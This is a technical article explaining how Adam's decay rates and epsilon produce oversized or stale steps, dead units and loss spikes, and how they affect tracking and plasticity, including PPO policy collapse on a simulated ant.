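Late in training the bias correction has no effect. If ε is negligible too, the size of the step, as a multiple of α, is

m / √v = [β1ⁿ + k(1 − β1ⁿ)] / √[β2ⁿ + k²(1 − β2ⁿ)]

Before the jump, the step is exactly 1. The table gives its size afterwards at the default decay rates.

| Updates since the jump | Very large k | k = 10 | k = 1.29 |
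|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.20 |
| 17 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

When k is very large, the old gradients hardly matter and the formula simplifies to (1 − β1ⁿ) / √(1 − β2ⁿ). The first step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. The step peaks at the twelfth update, when m has reached 72% of its new value but v only 1.2%, which gives 0.72/√0.012, or about 6.6. This is close to 7.3, the most that any sequence of gradients can produce at these settings. The step then shrinks slowly as v approaches its new value. A tenfold jump already gives a peak of 5.2, so the size of a large jump makes little difference.

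SGD's steps would grow by the full factor of k, but this would only return them to roughly the size they had early in training, when the network's errors were last this large. A step size that was safe then may still be safe, unless the loss has become more sharply curved. Adam's steps, however, were about α at the start of training and become several times larger after the jump.

These steps add up quickly if the gradient keeps its sign. Over the first 12 updates after a very large jump, the weight moves by about 68α instead of 12α. With α = 0.001, that is 0.068. A weight in a layer with 1,024 inputs typically starts at about √(2/1024), or 0.044, so Adam can move many weights by more than their initial size in those 12 updates.

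### Smaller jumps, reversals and slow drift

Some jumps are smaller. Ellis and colleagues measured the gradients of a PPO agent learning Craftax-Classic, a survival game. When the agent began training on a new batch of experience, the length of the whole gradient rose by about 29%, then fell below its earlier average. For k = 1.29, the formula peaks at only 1.27. It accounts for the initial overshoot in the agent's steps but not their rapid decline, because it assumes that the gradient stays at its new level. The measurement covers the whole network, so the gradients of some individual weights may have jumped much more, but the effect was probably far milder than after a redraw of all the labels. Ellis and colleagues proposed Adam-Rel, a modified optimiser that restarts the step count in the bias correction whenever the target changes.

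Redrawing fewer labels at a time also does less harm. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle's group trained convolutional networks on random CIFAR-10 labels and redrew between 1% and 100% of them at each change. They made smaller changes more often, so that every network went through the same total number of new labels. Redrawing 1% at a time hardly affected performance, but redrawing 10% sped up the decline considerably. This fits the idea that jumps in the gradient cause the harm, although a few new labels at a time may also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the optimiser.

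The formula also assumes that the gradient keeps its direction. *SingularClip* (2026) lists out-of-date optimiser statistics among three mechanisms of plasticity loss, and notes that gradients from earlier tasks may contradict those of the current one. If a weight's gradient reverses but stays the same size, v doesn't change, and the nth step after the reversal is α(1 − 2β1ⁿ) in the new direction. With β1 = 0.9 this is negative for the first six updates, so Adam moves the weight the wrong way, but only by about 2.4α in total. The step never exceeds α. At the default settings, a reversal alone is therefore much less dangerous than a jump in gradient size.

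If the gradient suddenly becomes smaller, Adam's steps become too small, and this lasts longer than the oversized steps do. After a tenfold drop, v still reflects the old gradients, and the step takes about 3,500 updates to recover to half its normal size. A network in this state learns slowly even if its weights are still trainable.

Slow drift requires a different calculation. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, treat training as a continuous process in which a gradient grows at a relative rate δ per update. If δ is small and steady, m lags behind the gradient by a fraction τ1δ and √v by a fraction τ2δ, where τ1 and τ2 are the lengths of the two memories, about 10 and 1,000 updates by default. The step is then approximately

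1 + (τ2 − τ1)δ

If the gradient grows by 0.01% per update, it increases tenfold in about 23,000 updates. Adam's step is still only about 10% too large, far less than the sixfold overshoot after a jump.

### Matching the decay rates

If β1 and β2 are equal, the extra term in this last formula disappears. The overshoot after a sudden jump disappears too. Write β for the common decay rate. The step is then

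[βⁿ + k(1 − βⁿ)] / √[βⁿ + k²(1 − βⁿ)]

The numerator is a weighted average of 1 and k, and the denominator is the square root of the average of 1 and k² with the same weights. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so the step can't exceed 1. For a tenfold jump with β = 0.9, the first step is 1.9/√10.9, or 0.58, and later steps rise towards 1.

The same reasoning applies to any sequence of gradients, because m and v then weight past gradients identically. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, prove the converse as well: v is at least m² for every sequence of gradients only if the two decay rates are equal. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) proves a related result, that only matched rates let one write Adam's step as

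m / √(m² + variance)

where the variance term is a running estimate of how far the gradients stray from their average. When the gradients are steady, this term is close to zero and Adam takes a full step. When they are noisy or have just changed, the term is large and the step is smaller. With unequal rates, Adam can respond to a sudden change by taking a larger step, just when its averages are least reliable.

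The rates don't have to be exactly equal for this to help. The table shows the effect of a very large jump when β1 = 0.9.

| β2 | First step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | never above 1 |

Lyle and colleagues used the last of these settings in their successful run. In theory, that setting should have prevented oversized steps without the added constant. Some language model developers already use β2 = 0.95, which removes almost all of the overshoot.

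If both rates are 0.999, the steps stay below α, but after the gradient reverses, Adam would keep moving a weight in the old direction for about 690 updates. Setting both to 0.9 shortens this to six updates, but v then averages over only about ten updates, which makes it a noisier estimate of the gradient's size.

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues checked their analysis on gradients from real training runs. The lag between the two memories accounted for a substantial part of the steps when the rates were unequal, while the steps depended mainly on the sign of the gradient when the rates were equal. Across six vision and language tasks, equal rates usually made step size vary more smoothly. The researchers do not claim that smoother steps lead to better predictions, and these tasks did not test plasticity.

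### Raising ε

The constant ε puts a floor under the denominator, so it only helps if it is large relative to the square root of v. Suppose a weight's gradient jumps from almost zero to 1. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the first step is still 3.2. With ε = 0.1, it is

0.1 / (0.032 + 0.1) = 0.76

But m keeps growing faster than √v, and the steps still peak at about 3.6 around the twentieth update. So in this example, ε = 0.1 delays the overshoot and roughly halves it. With ε = 1, no step exceeds 0.82, but the step eventually settles at 0.5 because Adam divides a gradient of 1 by 2.

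A larger ε also makes Adam slower on weights with small gradients. With ε = 0.1, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves by about 1% of α per update, instead of the full α. The larger ε is, the more Adam behaves like SGD with momentum.

Lyle and colleagues point out that DQN and similar algorithms often use a much larger ε than the library default. They suggest that practitioners had found by trial and error that this keeps training stable when targets change. According to Ellis and colleagues, an ε of 10⁻⁵ is common in reinforcement learning. That value halves the first step after a jump for a weight whose new gradient is about 0.0003, but barely changes the step for weights with much larger gradients. Many practitioners also clip the gradient, scaling it down when its length exceeds a limit, which directly limits k.

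### How a large step silences a unit

Oversized steps last for at most a few thousand updates, but they can do lasting damage by killing ReLU units. For example, each unit in the second hidden layer of the label-memorising network receives 1,024 inputs from other ReLU units, so none of its inputs is negative. On any one image, the gradient for each incoming weight is the unit's error signal multiplied by that weight's input. If a lower output from the unit would reduce the loss on most images, the gradients for nearly all its incoming weights have the same sign, and these weights fall together.

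SGD lowers each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights from rarely active inputs hardly move, whereas Adam lowers all the weights by similar amounts. If the inputs average 0.5, three ordinary Adam steps of 0.001 reduce the unit's weighted sum by about 1.5, while the first three steps after a very large jump in the gradient reduce it by about 6.3. A unit whose highest sum on any image is 4 would still activate on that image after the ordinary steps, but the oversized steps would leave it inactive on every image.

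Once the sum is negative for every image, the unit stays dead unless changes in the first hidden layer revive it. A dead unit in the first hidden layer cannot revive in this experiment, because its inputs are the pixels and the images never change.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that, in a small fully connected network memorising random MNIST labels, the number of dead units rose sharply early in training on new labels, while the network's predictions became much less certain. A network that is confidently wrong can reduce its loss quickly by spreading its probabilities more evenly, and reducing its units' outputs is one way to do that. There was also a burst of gradients that opposed all of a unit's incoming features at once, as one would expect if training was reducing the outputs of whole units. None of these effects appeared later in the task,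 when training was stable.

The problem also affects other types of unit to some extent. In convolutional networks with several activation functions, the number of almost linear "zombie units" jumped immediately after each change of labels.

### Momentum in units that receive no gradient

When a unit dies under plain SGD, its weights stay where they are. Adam keeps moving them for a while, because m still contains gradients from before the unit died. At the default settings, these extra steps add up to about nine times the size of the step on which the unit died. If that step was an oversized 3.2α, the weights therefore move about 29α further, probably in the direction that killed the unit, which makes it harder to revive.

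Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, call this the "stale momentum" problem. They built a network in which only the k most active units respond to each image, so most units are usually silent. A unit that is never among the top k gets no gradient and is effectively dead. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, tracked the dead units, and recorded the updates to individual units.

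| Optimiser | Updates to silent units | Updates when a unit becomes active again | Continued to kill units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | in proportion to the gradient | no |
| SGD with momentum | some | smaller than Adam's | no |
| RMSProp | none | largest | yes |
| Adam | largest | large | yes |

RMSProp killed units and SGD with momentum did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if movement during silence were the main cause. Bricken and colleagues therefore attribute more of the problem to the denominator. While a unit is silent its squared gradient is zero, so v decays, and the next gradient is very large by comparison. This is the same jump as in the formula above, except that it can happen every time a rarely used unit becomes active.

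In a simplified test, a single weight received isolated gradients of 0.2 with gaps between them. The decay rates were 0.99 for v and 0.9 for m. After a long gap, RMSProp's first step was 10α and Adam's was α. Adam's first step is smaller because m spreads the effect of a gradient over many updates. In total, one isolated gradient still moves the weight by about 10α with these settings, as it does with RMSProp, and by about 32α with β2 = 0.999. When gradients arrive steadily, each one contributes only about α.

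The images and labels in this experiment did not change, so Adam can kill units without any distribution shift. An ordinary ReLU network trained with Adam or RMSProp on the same images lost up to 95% of its units, with little effect on accuracy. SGD, with or without momentum, killed none. So a network can do well on its current task while losing most of the units it might need for later ones.

Bricken and colleagues were mainly interested in catastrophic forgetting, which gets worse when new tasks have fewer live units to share. On their sequence of image tasks, SGD worked best, followed by SGD with momentum, and Adam and RMSProp did worse. They suggest trying a "sparse" version of Adam that skips silent units, but expect it not to fix the larger problem, because the denominator would still be out of date when a unit became active again.

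### Loss spikes on unchanging data

Adam can also create a jump in the gradient by itself. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied surges in the loss during training on a fixed task. The preconditioner in the title is the factor 1/√v̂ by which Adam rescales each gradient.

Their simplest example is the loss ½θ², which has a curvature of 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges if its step size is below 2. Adam has no such safe range. As θ approaches zero, its gradient shrinks, v shrinks with it, and the ratio α/√v̂ rises. Momentum raises the limit for this ratio from 2 to

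2 × (1 + β1) / (1 − β1)

which is 38 for β1 = 0.9. Bai and colleagues found that the loss spiked each time the ratio reached about 38, whatever the step size. A smaller α only meant that v had to shrink further first.

The delay in v then makes the instability worse. In one run with β2 = 0.99, the ratio crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradient began to grow. But the gradient was still so small compared with √v that v kept shrinking by about 1% per step. The gradient did not become large enough to push v up again until step 845, and by then the loss had surged. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v responded at once, and the loss showed only small oscillations.

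The same pattern appeared in larger models. A transformer with about 10 million weights had seven spikes, and before each one, v decayed in several layers at almost exactly the rate set by β2. Lowering β2 to 0.9 reduced the spikes. Lower values of β2 also made spikes less frequent in a language model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). In a small two-layer network, raising ε to 0.1 at the onset of a spike suppressed it.

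Bai and colleagues prove their account only for the one-dimensional loss. In large networks, they expect curvature and the preconditioner to act together, and they have not separated the two effects. Plain gradient descent also produced spikes in one of their small networks, so v can't be the only cause. Not every spike is harmful, and the loss often recovers. Bai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of spike in transformers, ranging from neutral to catastrophic, but have no precise way to tell them apart.

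## A moving optimum: when Adam tracks better than SGD and when worse

After an abrupt change of labels, Adam's averages are out of date for a while and then catch up. If the best weights instead move a little at every step, the averages never catch up completely. Following a moving optimum is called tracking. A common measure of tracking error is the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones.

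### SGD and a moving minimum

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, analyse how well SGD tracks a moving minimum with and without momentum. They assume the loss always has a single minimum, which moves by about Δ per step, and the optimiser receives the gradient plus random noise of variance σ². They also assume the curvature of the loss is between µ and L in every direction.

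Suppose a single weight is trained without noise, and the minimum moves a distance Δ in the same direction at every step. The gradient is µ times the distance to the minimum, so SGD with learning rate α falls behind until its steps are also Δ long, which happens at a distance of Δ/(αµ). With µ = 1, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the weight stays 0.1 behind the minimum.

A larger step size shortens this lag but also makes the weights react more to noise. Sahu and colleagues proved that SGD's expected squared error in the long run is at most a constant times

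Δ²/(α²µ²) + σ²α/µ

The best step size under their bound is (8Δ²/(µσ²))^(1/3), provided this is small enough for stable training. For Δ = 0.01, σ² = 0.1 and µ = 1, it is 0.2. The best step size quadruples if the minimum moves eight times as fast, and halves if the noise variance is eight times as large.

### Does momentum make tracking worse?

For SGD with momentum β, the bound becomes

(2 + β)²Δ²/(α²µ²) + σ²α/(µ(1 − β))

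At β = 0.9 and the same α, the noise term is ten times as large as without momentum. The proof also requires α to be at most µ(1 − β)²/(4L²), which is only 0.0025 for µ = L = 1.

Sahu and colleagues tested this on a bowl-shaped loss with 100 weights and Δ = 0.01, averaging 20 runs of 5,000 steps. With the same step size α, momentum often did far worse than plain SGD. But momentum adds up successive steps, so its effective step size is about α/(1 − β). The table compares some of their results by effective step size.

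| Method | α | α/(1 − β) | Error, σ² = 0.1 | Error, σ² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 4.1 |
| Momentum, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 40.7 |

With equal effective step sizes, momentum did no worse than SGD. The large error in the last row grows almost in proportion to the noise variance, so it comes from amplified noise rather than lag. In the one-weight example, momentum of 0.9 would cut the lag to a tenth at the same α.

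Sahu and colleagues also proved a lower bound: on some sequences of losses, momentum must lag for a long time after each change. The bound applies only to step sizes below a constant times (1 − β)²/L. Momentum can be stable at much larger step sizes on a simple quadratic loss, so the result doesn't show that well-tuned momentum must do worse than SGD.

*Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates* (2024) concludes that momentum and gradually discounting old gradients are both necessary. It treats the choice of each update as a prediction problem and constructs a sequence on which methods lacking either feature do badly. The two results don't contradict each other, because the moving target in this paper is the best next update, not the minimum of the loss.

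### Four sources of error in Adam

The same group's follow-up analysis extends the theory to Adam. It assumes that the noise rarely takes extreme values and that Adam keeps the weights inside a region of diameter R that also contains the moving minimum. Its most restrictive assumption is that after Adam divides each weight's gradient by √v̂ + ε, the average gradient still pulls the weights towards the minimum with a strength of at least µ.

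A small Adam step can move the weights away from the minimum even when the loss is a convex quadratic. Take two weights, x and y, whose gradients are x + 0.8y and 0.8x + y, so the minimum is at x = y = 0. At x = 1 and y = −2, the gradients are −0.6 and −1.2, and a small SGD step brings the weights closer to the minimum. If Adam multiplies the first gradient by 9 and the second by 1, they become −5.4 and −1.2. The distance to the minimum then grows, because x moves away from zero much faster than y approaches it.

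When the assumption holds, four terms limit Adam's long-run squared error. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of weights, σ² is the noise variance in any one direction, and µ is the strength of the rescaled pull.

| Source of error | Size | Effect of Adam's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Δ²/(α²µ²) | falls as α rises |
| Stale first moment | L²R²β1²/(ε²µ²) | rises with β1 |
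| Gradient noise | σ²d(1 − β1)/((1 + β1)ε²µ²) | falls as β1 rises |
| Fluctuating second moment | (L²R² + σ²d)²(1 − β2)/(ε⁴µ²) | falls as β2 or ε rises |

Raising β1 from 0 to 0.9 divides the noise term by 19, because Adam averages over more gradients. It also raises the factor β1² from 0 to 0.81, because more of them point to where the minimum used to be. Plain SGD has no such term, so it can do better when the minimum moves fast and the gradients are accurate. Adam's averaging is more useful when the minimum hardly moves and the gradients are noisy.

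A larger ε sharply reduces the last term, but it also weakens the rescaled pull µ, which makes the drift term larger. This may explain why Lyle and colleagues found Adam more stable after task changes with a larger ε and a lower β2. It supports only the larger ε, since the long-run error bound favours a high β2.

The bound favours a high β2 because its last term measures only how much the newest gradient can disturb v. The analysis treats everything already in v as part of the rescaling, even if it is far out of date, and assumes that the rescaled gradient still pulls towards the minimum. The bound therefore has no separate penalty for v adapting slowly after an abrupt jump, which causes oversized steps.

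### Four simulations

The follow-up compares SGD and Adam on four problems, each with a drift-dominated and a noise-dominated version. In least squares, the optimiser fits 50 weights, with curvature between 1 and 10. In the teacher–student problem, a network with 100 inputs and 128 hidden ReLU units learns to match a similar network whose weights keep changing. In phase retrieval, the optimiser has to recover 50 weights from the squares of their weighted sums, so the sign of each sum is lost. In matrix factorisation, it approximates a 60 × 60 matrix by the product of two matrices with five columns each.

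The table gives the drift and noise settings from the appendix, where ℓ stands for ln(t + 2) and t is the step number.

| Problem | Steps | High drift: Δ, σ | High noise: Δ, σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 800 | ℓ, 0.0005ℓ | 0.0005ℓ, 10ℓ |
| Teacher–student | 500 | 5ℓ, 0.001ℓ | 0.0005ℓ, 100ℓ |
| Phase retrieval | 500 | 10ℓ, 0.01ℓ | 0.0001ℓ, 10ℓ |
| Matrix factorisation | 500 | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.0005, 1 |

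The experimenters tried step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 for both optimisers. For each optimiser, problem and version, they chose the step size with the lowest average error in the second half of training, and then averaged ten runs. They left Adam's decay rates and ε at their default values.

SGD did better in the versions dominated by drift and Adam in those dominated by noise, as the theory suggests. The evidence from matrix factorisation is less clear. The main text describes a fixed target where only the noise increases, which can't show how an optimiser handles drift, but the appendix describes a moving target.

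The range of step sizes may also explain SGD's advantage in least squares. Adam normally moves each weight by at most about α per step, however far away the minimum is. With α = 0.03 and 50 weights, a step covers at most about 0.03 × √50 = 0.21 units. The minimum moves by 0.7 units on the first step and 6.7 on the last. Its moves are in random directions and partly cancel, but it typically ends about 160 units from its starting point. Adam could cover only about 170 units in 800 ordinary steps, even in a straight line.

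Adam would therefore have tracked the optimum poorly even if its averages had been up to date. SGD's steps grow with the gradient, so they get longer as it falls further behind the optimum. A fairer test would increase Adam's step size until its results stopped improving.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) makes a related criticism, that Adam and RMSProp normalise the size of their steps but do not adjust the step size to reduce the loss. This may not be enough when the data keep changing. Algorithms such as IDBD do learn step sizes from the loss, but they can be unstable and are sensitive to one of their own settings.

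The follow-up also varied Adam's settings one at a time, on a simple bowl and in phase retrieval. Under fast drift, a higher β1 made tracking worse on both problems. Under heavy noise, a higher β1 helped in phase retrieval but made little difference on the bowl. A higher β2 helped on both problems, under fast drift and under heavy noise.

*Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Zheng, Jin and Guo, 2026) develops a separate theory of tracking with Adam. Its guarantee for tracking the weights requires the data to keep providing information about every direction in weight space, because otherwise some weights could be wrong without affecting the predictions. Its guarantee for prediction error doesn't need this condition.

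### Does the theory apply to ordinary Adam?

All the results for Adam are upper bounds, so comparing them with SGD's can't prove that either optimiser is worse. If one error is at most 5 and the other at most 8, the second may still be smaller. The follow-up has no lower bound for Adam and leaves proving one to future work.

The bounds also don't establish Adam's advantage under noise. SGD's noise term shrinks as α falls, so when the minimum is fixed, a small enough α makes its long-run error as small as one likes. Adam's noise term doesn't depend on α. The evidence that Adam does better under noise therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

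The tracking proof also requires a tiny step size:

α ≤ µε²/(4L²)

For µ = L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit is 10⁻¹⁶/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Adam's default step size of 0.001 is 40 trillion times larger. The main text also divides the limit by G + ε, where G is the largest gradient, but this barely changes the number when G = 1.

Changing µ doesn't make the default settings meet the step-size limit. The rescaled pull can't be stronger than L/ε, so the limit is never above ε/(4L), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for L = 1 and the default ε. To allow a step size of 0.001 with µ = L = 1, ε would have to be at least 0.063, over six million times its default. A second theorem in the follow-up drops the assumption about the rescaled pull and bounds the size of the gradient instead of the tracking error, but it also requires α ≤ ε/(4L).

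Even with a permitted step size, the bound is uninformative at the usual β1 of 0.9. With the constants from the appendix's proof, the stale-gradient term is at least 80β1²R², or about 65R². But the weights and the minimum both lie in a region of diameter R, so the squared distance between them can't exceed R². The theory helps identify possible sources of error, but it doesn't predict their size in ordinary training.

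### Falling behind and losing plasticity

An optimiser can lag behind a moving target without any loss of plasticity. In the SGD analysis, the influence of the starting point fades at the same rate throughout training, so if the target stopped, SGD would close the gap as quickly late in training as early on. A network that has lost plasticity may not recover. Gradient steps can't leave the traps that Joudaki and colleagues describe, however long the target stays still.

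Linear models illustrate the difference between lagging behind a moving optimum and losing plasticity. A linear model can lag, as in the least-squares simulation, but *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which linear models seemed to keep learning without losing plasticity. The teacher–student simulation uses a nonlinear network, but it lasts only 500 steps and doesn't compare the network with a freshly initialised one, so it can't show whether Adam or SGD damaged the network's ability to learn.

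To distinguish lag from loss of plasticity, one could clear the optimiser's averages and train the old network and a fresh one on the same probe task. If the old network learns the task as well as the fresh one, its earlier error was only lag.

Loss of plasticity can nevertheless make lag worse. If the curvature µ fell to a tenth, SGD's lag behind a steadily moving minimum would grow tenfold. A network that loses curvature in useful directions could therefore track the minimum less well even if its data changed no faster.

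Growing weights could have a similar effect. The proof in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that gradient descent can follow a gradually changing task also limits the size of each change. The largest change it allows is

(r − c)/(r − c + ‖θ\*‖)

where r is the radius of the valley, c limits how far the weights are from the old minimum, and ‖θ\*‖ is the size of the weights at that minimum. For r = 1 and c = 0.5, weights of size 4.5 allow a change of 10%, while weights of size 45 allow only about 1%. This is because the proof treats each change as a small stretching or rotation of weight space, which moves a distant minimum further than a near one. If the valley doesn't widen as the weights grow, a network could lose track of changes that it once followed easily.

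## A simulated ant: Adam's settings in policy-gradient learning

The analysis of sudden jumps in the gradient favours equal decay rates for Adam's two averages. Dohare and colleagues tried equal rates on a simulated robot that had to keep relearning how to walk. The robot did much better, but its performance still declined.

### Walking on a changing floor

The robot is an ant-like body with eight joints, and the agent sets the torque at each joint on every time step. The reward for each step is 1 plus the distance moved forwards, minus penalties for large torques and hard contact with the ground. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the ant jumps too high.

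Every 2 million steps, the experimenters changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor. They drew the new coefficient from between 0.02 and 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so a value below 0.2 was as likely as one above it. The fastest gait depends on the friction, so the agent had to adapt after each change.

Dohare and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, which updates the networks several times on each new batch of experience. They used Adam to train separate networks for the policy and the value function, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. The table compares four versions over 100 runs. "Tuned Adam" is their name for Adam with both decay rates set to 0.99.

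| Version | β1, β2 | L2 strength | Performance as the friction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.9, 0.999 | none | good until the first change, then worse and worse |
| Tuned Adam | 0.99, 0.99 | none | much better, but declined after the first two changes |
| Tuned Adam with L2 | 0.99, 0.99 | 10⁻³ | largely maintained |
| Tuned Adam with continual backpropagation and L2 | 0.99, 0.99 | 10⁻⁴ | little or no decline |

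### Collapse on an unchanging floor

In a second test, the friction stayed at an intermediate value for 50 million steps, with 30 runs per version. Standard PPO's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, just before the reward starts to fall.

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood had already described this failure in a 2023 workshop paper, *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In policy collapse, an agent's performance falls with continued training even though its task stays the same. They blamed the sudden, large weight changes that standard Adam can make when the data change, and recommended equal decay rates. The data change even when the floor stays constant, because an ant that walks better reaches new speeds and postures.

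The collapse involves two failures. The agent forgot a good policy, as the fall in reward shows, and then failed to recover, which Dohare and colleagues interpret as loss of plasticity. As a rough comparison, the same agent learned to walk within its first 3 million steps but, after collapsing, did not relearn in the last 30 million. But an ant that fails in every episode gathers little experience of walking, so even a fully plastic network might learn nothing useful from its data. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general has this problem. Training the collapsed network on random targets would have shown how much of the failure was due to its weights.

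Under standard PPO, the network changed in the usual ways: most units became dormant, the rank of its features dropped markedly, and its weights kept growing.

Standard PPO also got substantially worse on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, in runs of up to 100 million steps. Performance on Walker still declined somewhat with L2 regularisation, but continual backpropagation with L2 prevented the decline on all three robots.

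### How much did retuning Adam fix?

To see why equal decay rates helped, Dohare and colleagues measured how far the weights moved in each update cycle and recorded the largest movement in every million steps. Standard Adam made very large updates throughout training. Tuned Adam's largest updates were substantially smaller, as expected, because equal decay rates keep each weight's step within α.

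With tuned Adam, the weights still grew steadily and performance still declined, so retuning removed only part of the damage and the rest needed another remedy. The versions that kept their performance also used Adam, so Adam doesn't inevitably destroy plasticity in this task. No version used SGD, so it is unknown whether SGD would have done better or worse.

The experiment also left out standard Adam with L2 regularisation. L2 might have been enough without the retuning.

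A further difficulty is that tuning changed both decay rates. Lowering β2 from 0.999 to 0.99 while keeping β1 at 0.9 would already cut the largest step after a big, lasting jump in the gradient by about two thirds. Raising β1 to 0.99 has a separate effect, because m then averages about 100 gradients instead of 10. If the gradients were pure noise, the typical size of m relative to a single gradient would be

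√((1 − β1) / (1 + β1))

This is 0.23 for β1 = 0.9 and 0.07 for β1 = 0.99, so each step would be about a third as long. But successive steps would point in more similar directions, which would offset some of the reduction over a whole cycle. PPO's gradients are noisy, so part of the improvement may have come from heavier averaging rather than from matching the rates. A run with both rates at 0.9 would help separate the two effects.

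Equal rates also failed in *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024). A PPO agent learned to drive in a racing game, reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps and became unstable after 600,000. With both rates at 0.99, it passed 700 in under 100,000 steps, faster than the other agents, but it also collapsed very quickly. The project was small and involved little tuning, and the experimenters suspected that 0.99 was the wrong value for their task. Still, the result suggests that matching the rates does not always prevent collapse.

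### Small weights and fresh units

L2 regularisation prevented the ant's performance from declining only at a fairly high strength of 10⁻³. With weaker penalties, performance still fell sharply, and with stronger ones it was always low. Even at 10⁻³, the weights became so small that the agent couldn't settle on good behaviour, and it stayed stuck with a mediocre gait. Adding noise, as Shrink and Perturb does, brought no marked improvement over L2 alone.

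With continual backpropagation, a penalty of 10⁻⁴ was enough. The replacement rate was also 10⁻⁴, which replaces one unit about every 39 updates in a layer of 256. Few units were dormant, the rank stayed high, and on the constant floor the reward was still rising after 50 million steps. The result was sensitive to the replacement rate, but not to the penalty's strength or the age at which units became eligible for replacement.

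ReDo, which reinitialises all dormant units at intervals, did less well than continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues tried 15 combinations of threshold and interval on the ant, again with tuned Adam and an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴. The best combination did much better than standard PPO, but its performance still declined and was worse than with L2 alone. The L2-only agent had a penalty ten times as strong, so its better performance doesn't show that resetting dormant units did harm. The comparison with continual backpropagation is fairer because both methods had the same penalty, although Dohare and colleagues call it preliminary.

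### Damaged networks or too little exploration?

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the ant's decline in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded how much the agents varied their actions.

For each joint, the policy network outputs an average torque μ, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Training adjusts σ along with the weights. As the policy settles on particular actions, σ tends to shrink, so the agent explores alternatives less.

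A small σ also makes the loss steeper and more sharply curved. PPO changes the log-probability of actions, which for a single joint and an action a is

−(a − μ)² / (2σ²) − ln σ + constant

The gradient with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², and the curvature is 1/σ². Since a − μ is typically about σ in size, the gradient is about 1/σ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows tenfold and the curvature 100-fold. Grieco and colleagues proved that similar relationships hold for PPO's full loss, under some conditions on the averages involved. When they tested this on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ every 500 iterations, the gradient and sharpness changed at close to the predicted rates.

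Adam cancels the growth of the gradient, so its steps stay near α, but they don't shrink to suit the sharper curvature. An update that moves the average torque by 0.05 moves it a twentieth of σ when σ is 1, but half of σ when σ is 0.1. By this reasoning, Adam protects a PPO agent better than SGD would, because SGD's steps would also grow with the gradient, but it doesn't protect the agent enough.

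The ant's reward collapsed along with σ. L2 regularisation, with or without continual backpropagation, kept σ from shrinking as much. One possible reason is that programs often store ln σ instead of σ. An L2 penalty that includes ln σ pulls it towards 0, and therefore pulls σ towards 1.

Grieco and colleagues then took the σ values from agents trained with tuned Adam and L2 and imposed them on standard PPO throughout training. It did about as well as the agents with L2, reaching a reward of around 4,000. The name "standard PPO" implies that it kept its usual decay rates. If so, those rates did little harm once the agent explored enough. Unequal rates may still contribute to the original failure, because Adam also trains σ.

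In another run, σ shrank as it does in standard PPO, but the step size was reduced in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000. The agent may have explored too little to find better gaits, or its steps may have become too small to learn them.

The same study casts doubt on the advantage of continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues had scored agents while the agents were adding noise to their actions, so differences in σ affected the scores. When Grieco and colleagues tested the final policies without this noise, continual backpropagation with L2 scored about 20% lower than L2 alone. Standard PPO with the imposed σ matched L2.

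They also offer a reason why equal decay rates only delay the collapse. As σ shrinks, both the gradient and the curvature grow. Unequal rates turn the growing gradient into oversized steps. Equal rates prevent this, but the curvature still rises. The growing gradient can't account for very large updates if σ shrinks smoothly, because Adam's steps hardly lengthen when the gradient grows slowly. Such updates need a sudden jump in the gradient, for instance after a change of friction. The argument about curvature is more convincing, since a step of fixed length becomes riskier as the curvature rises.

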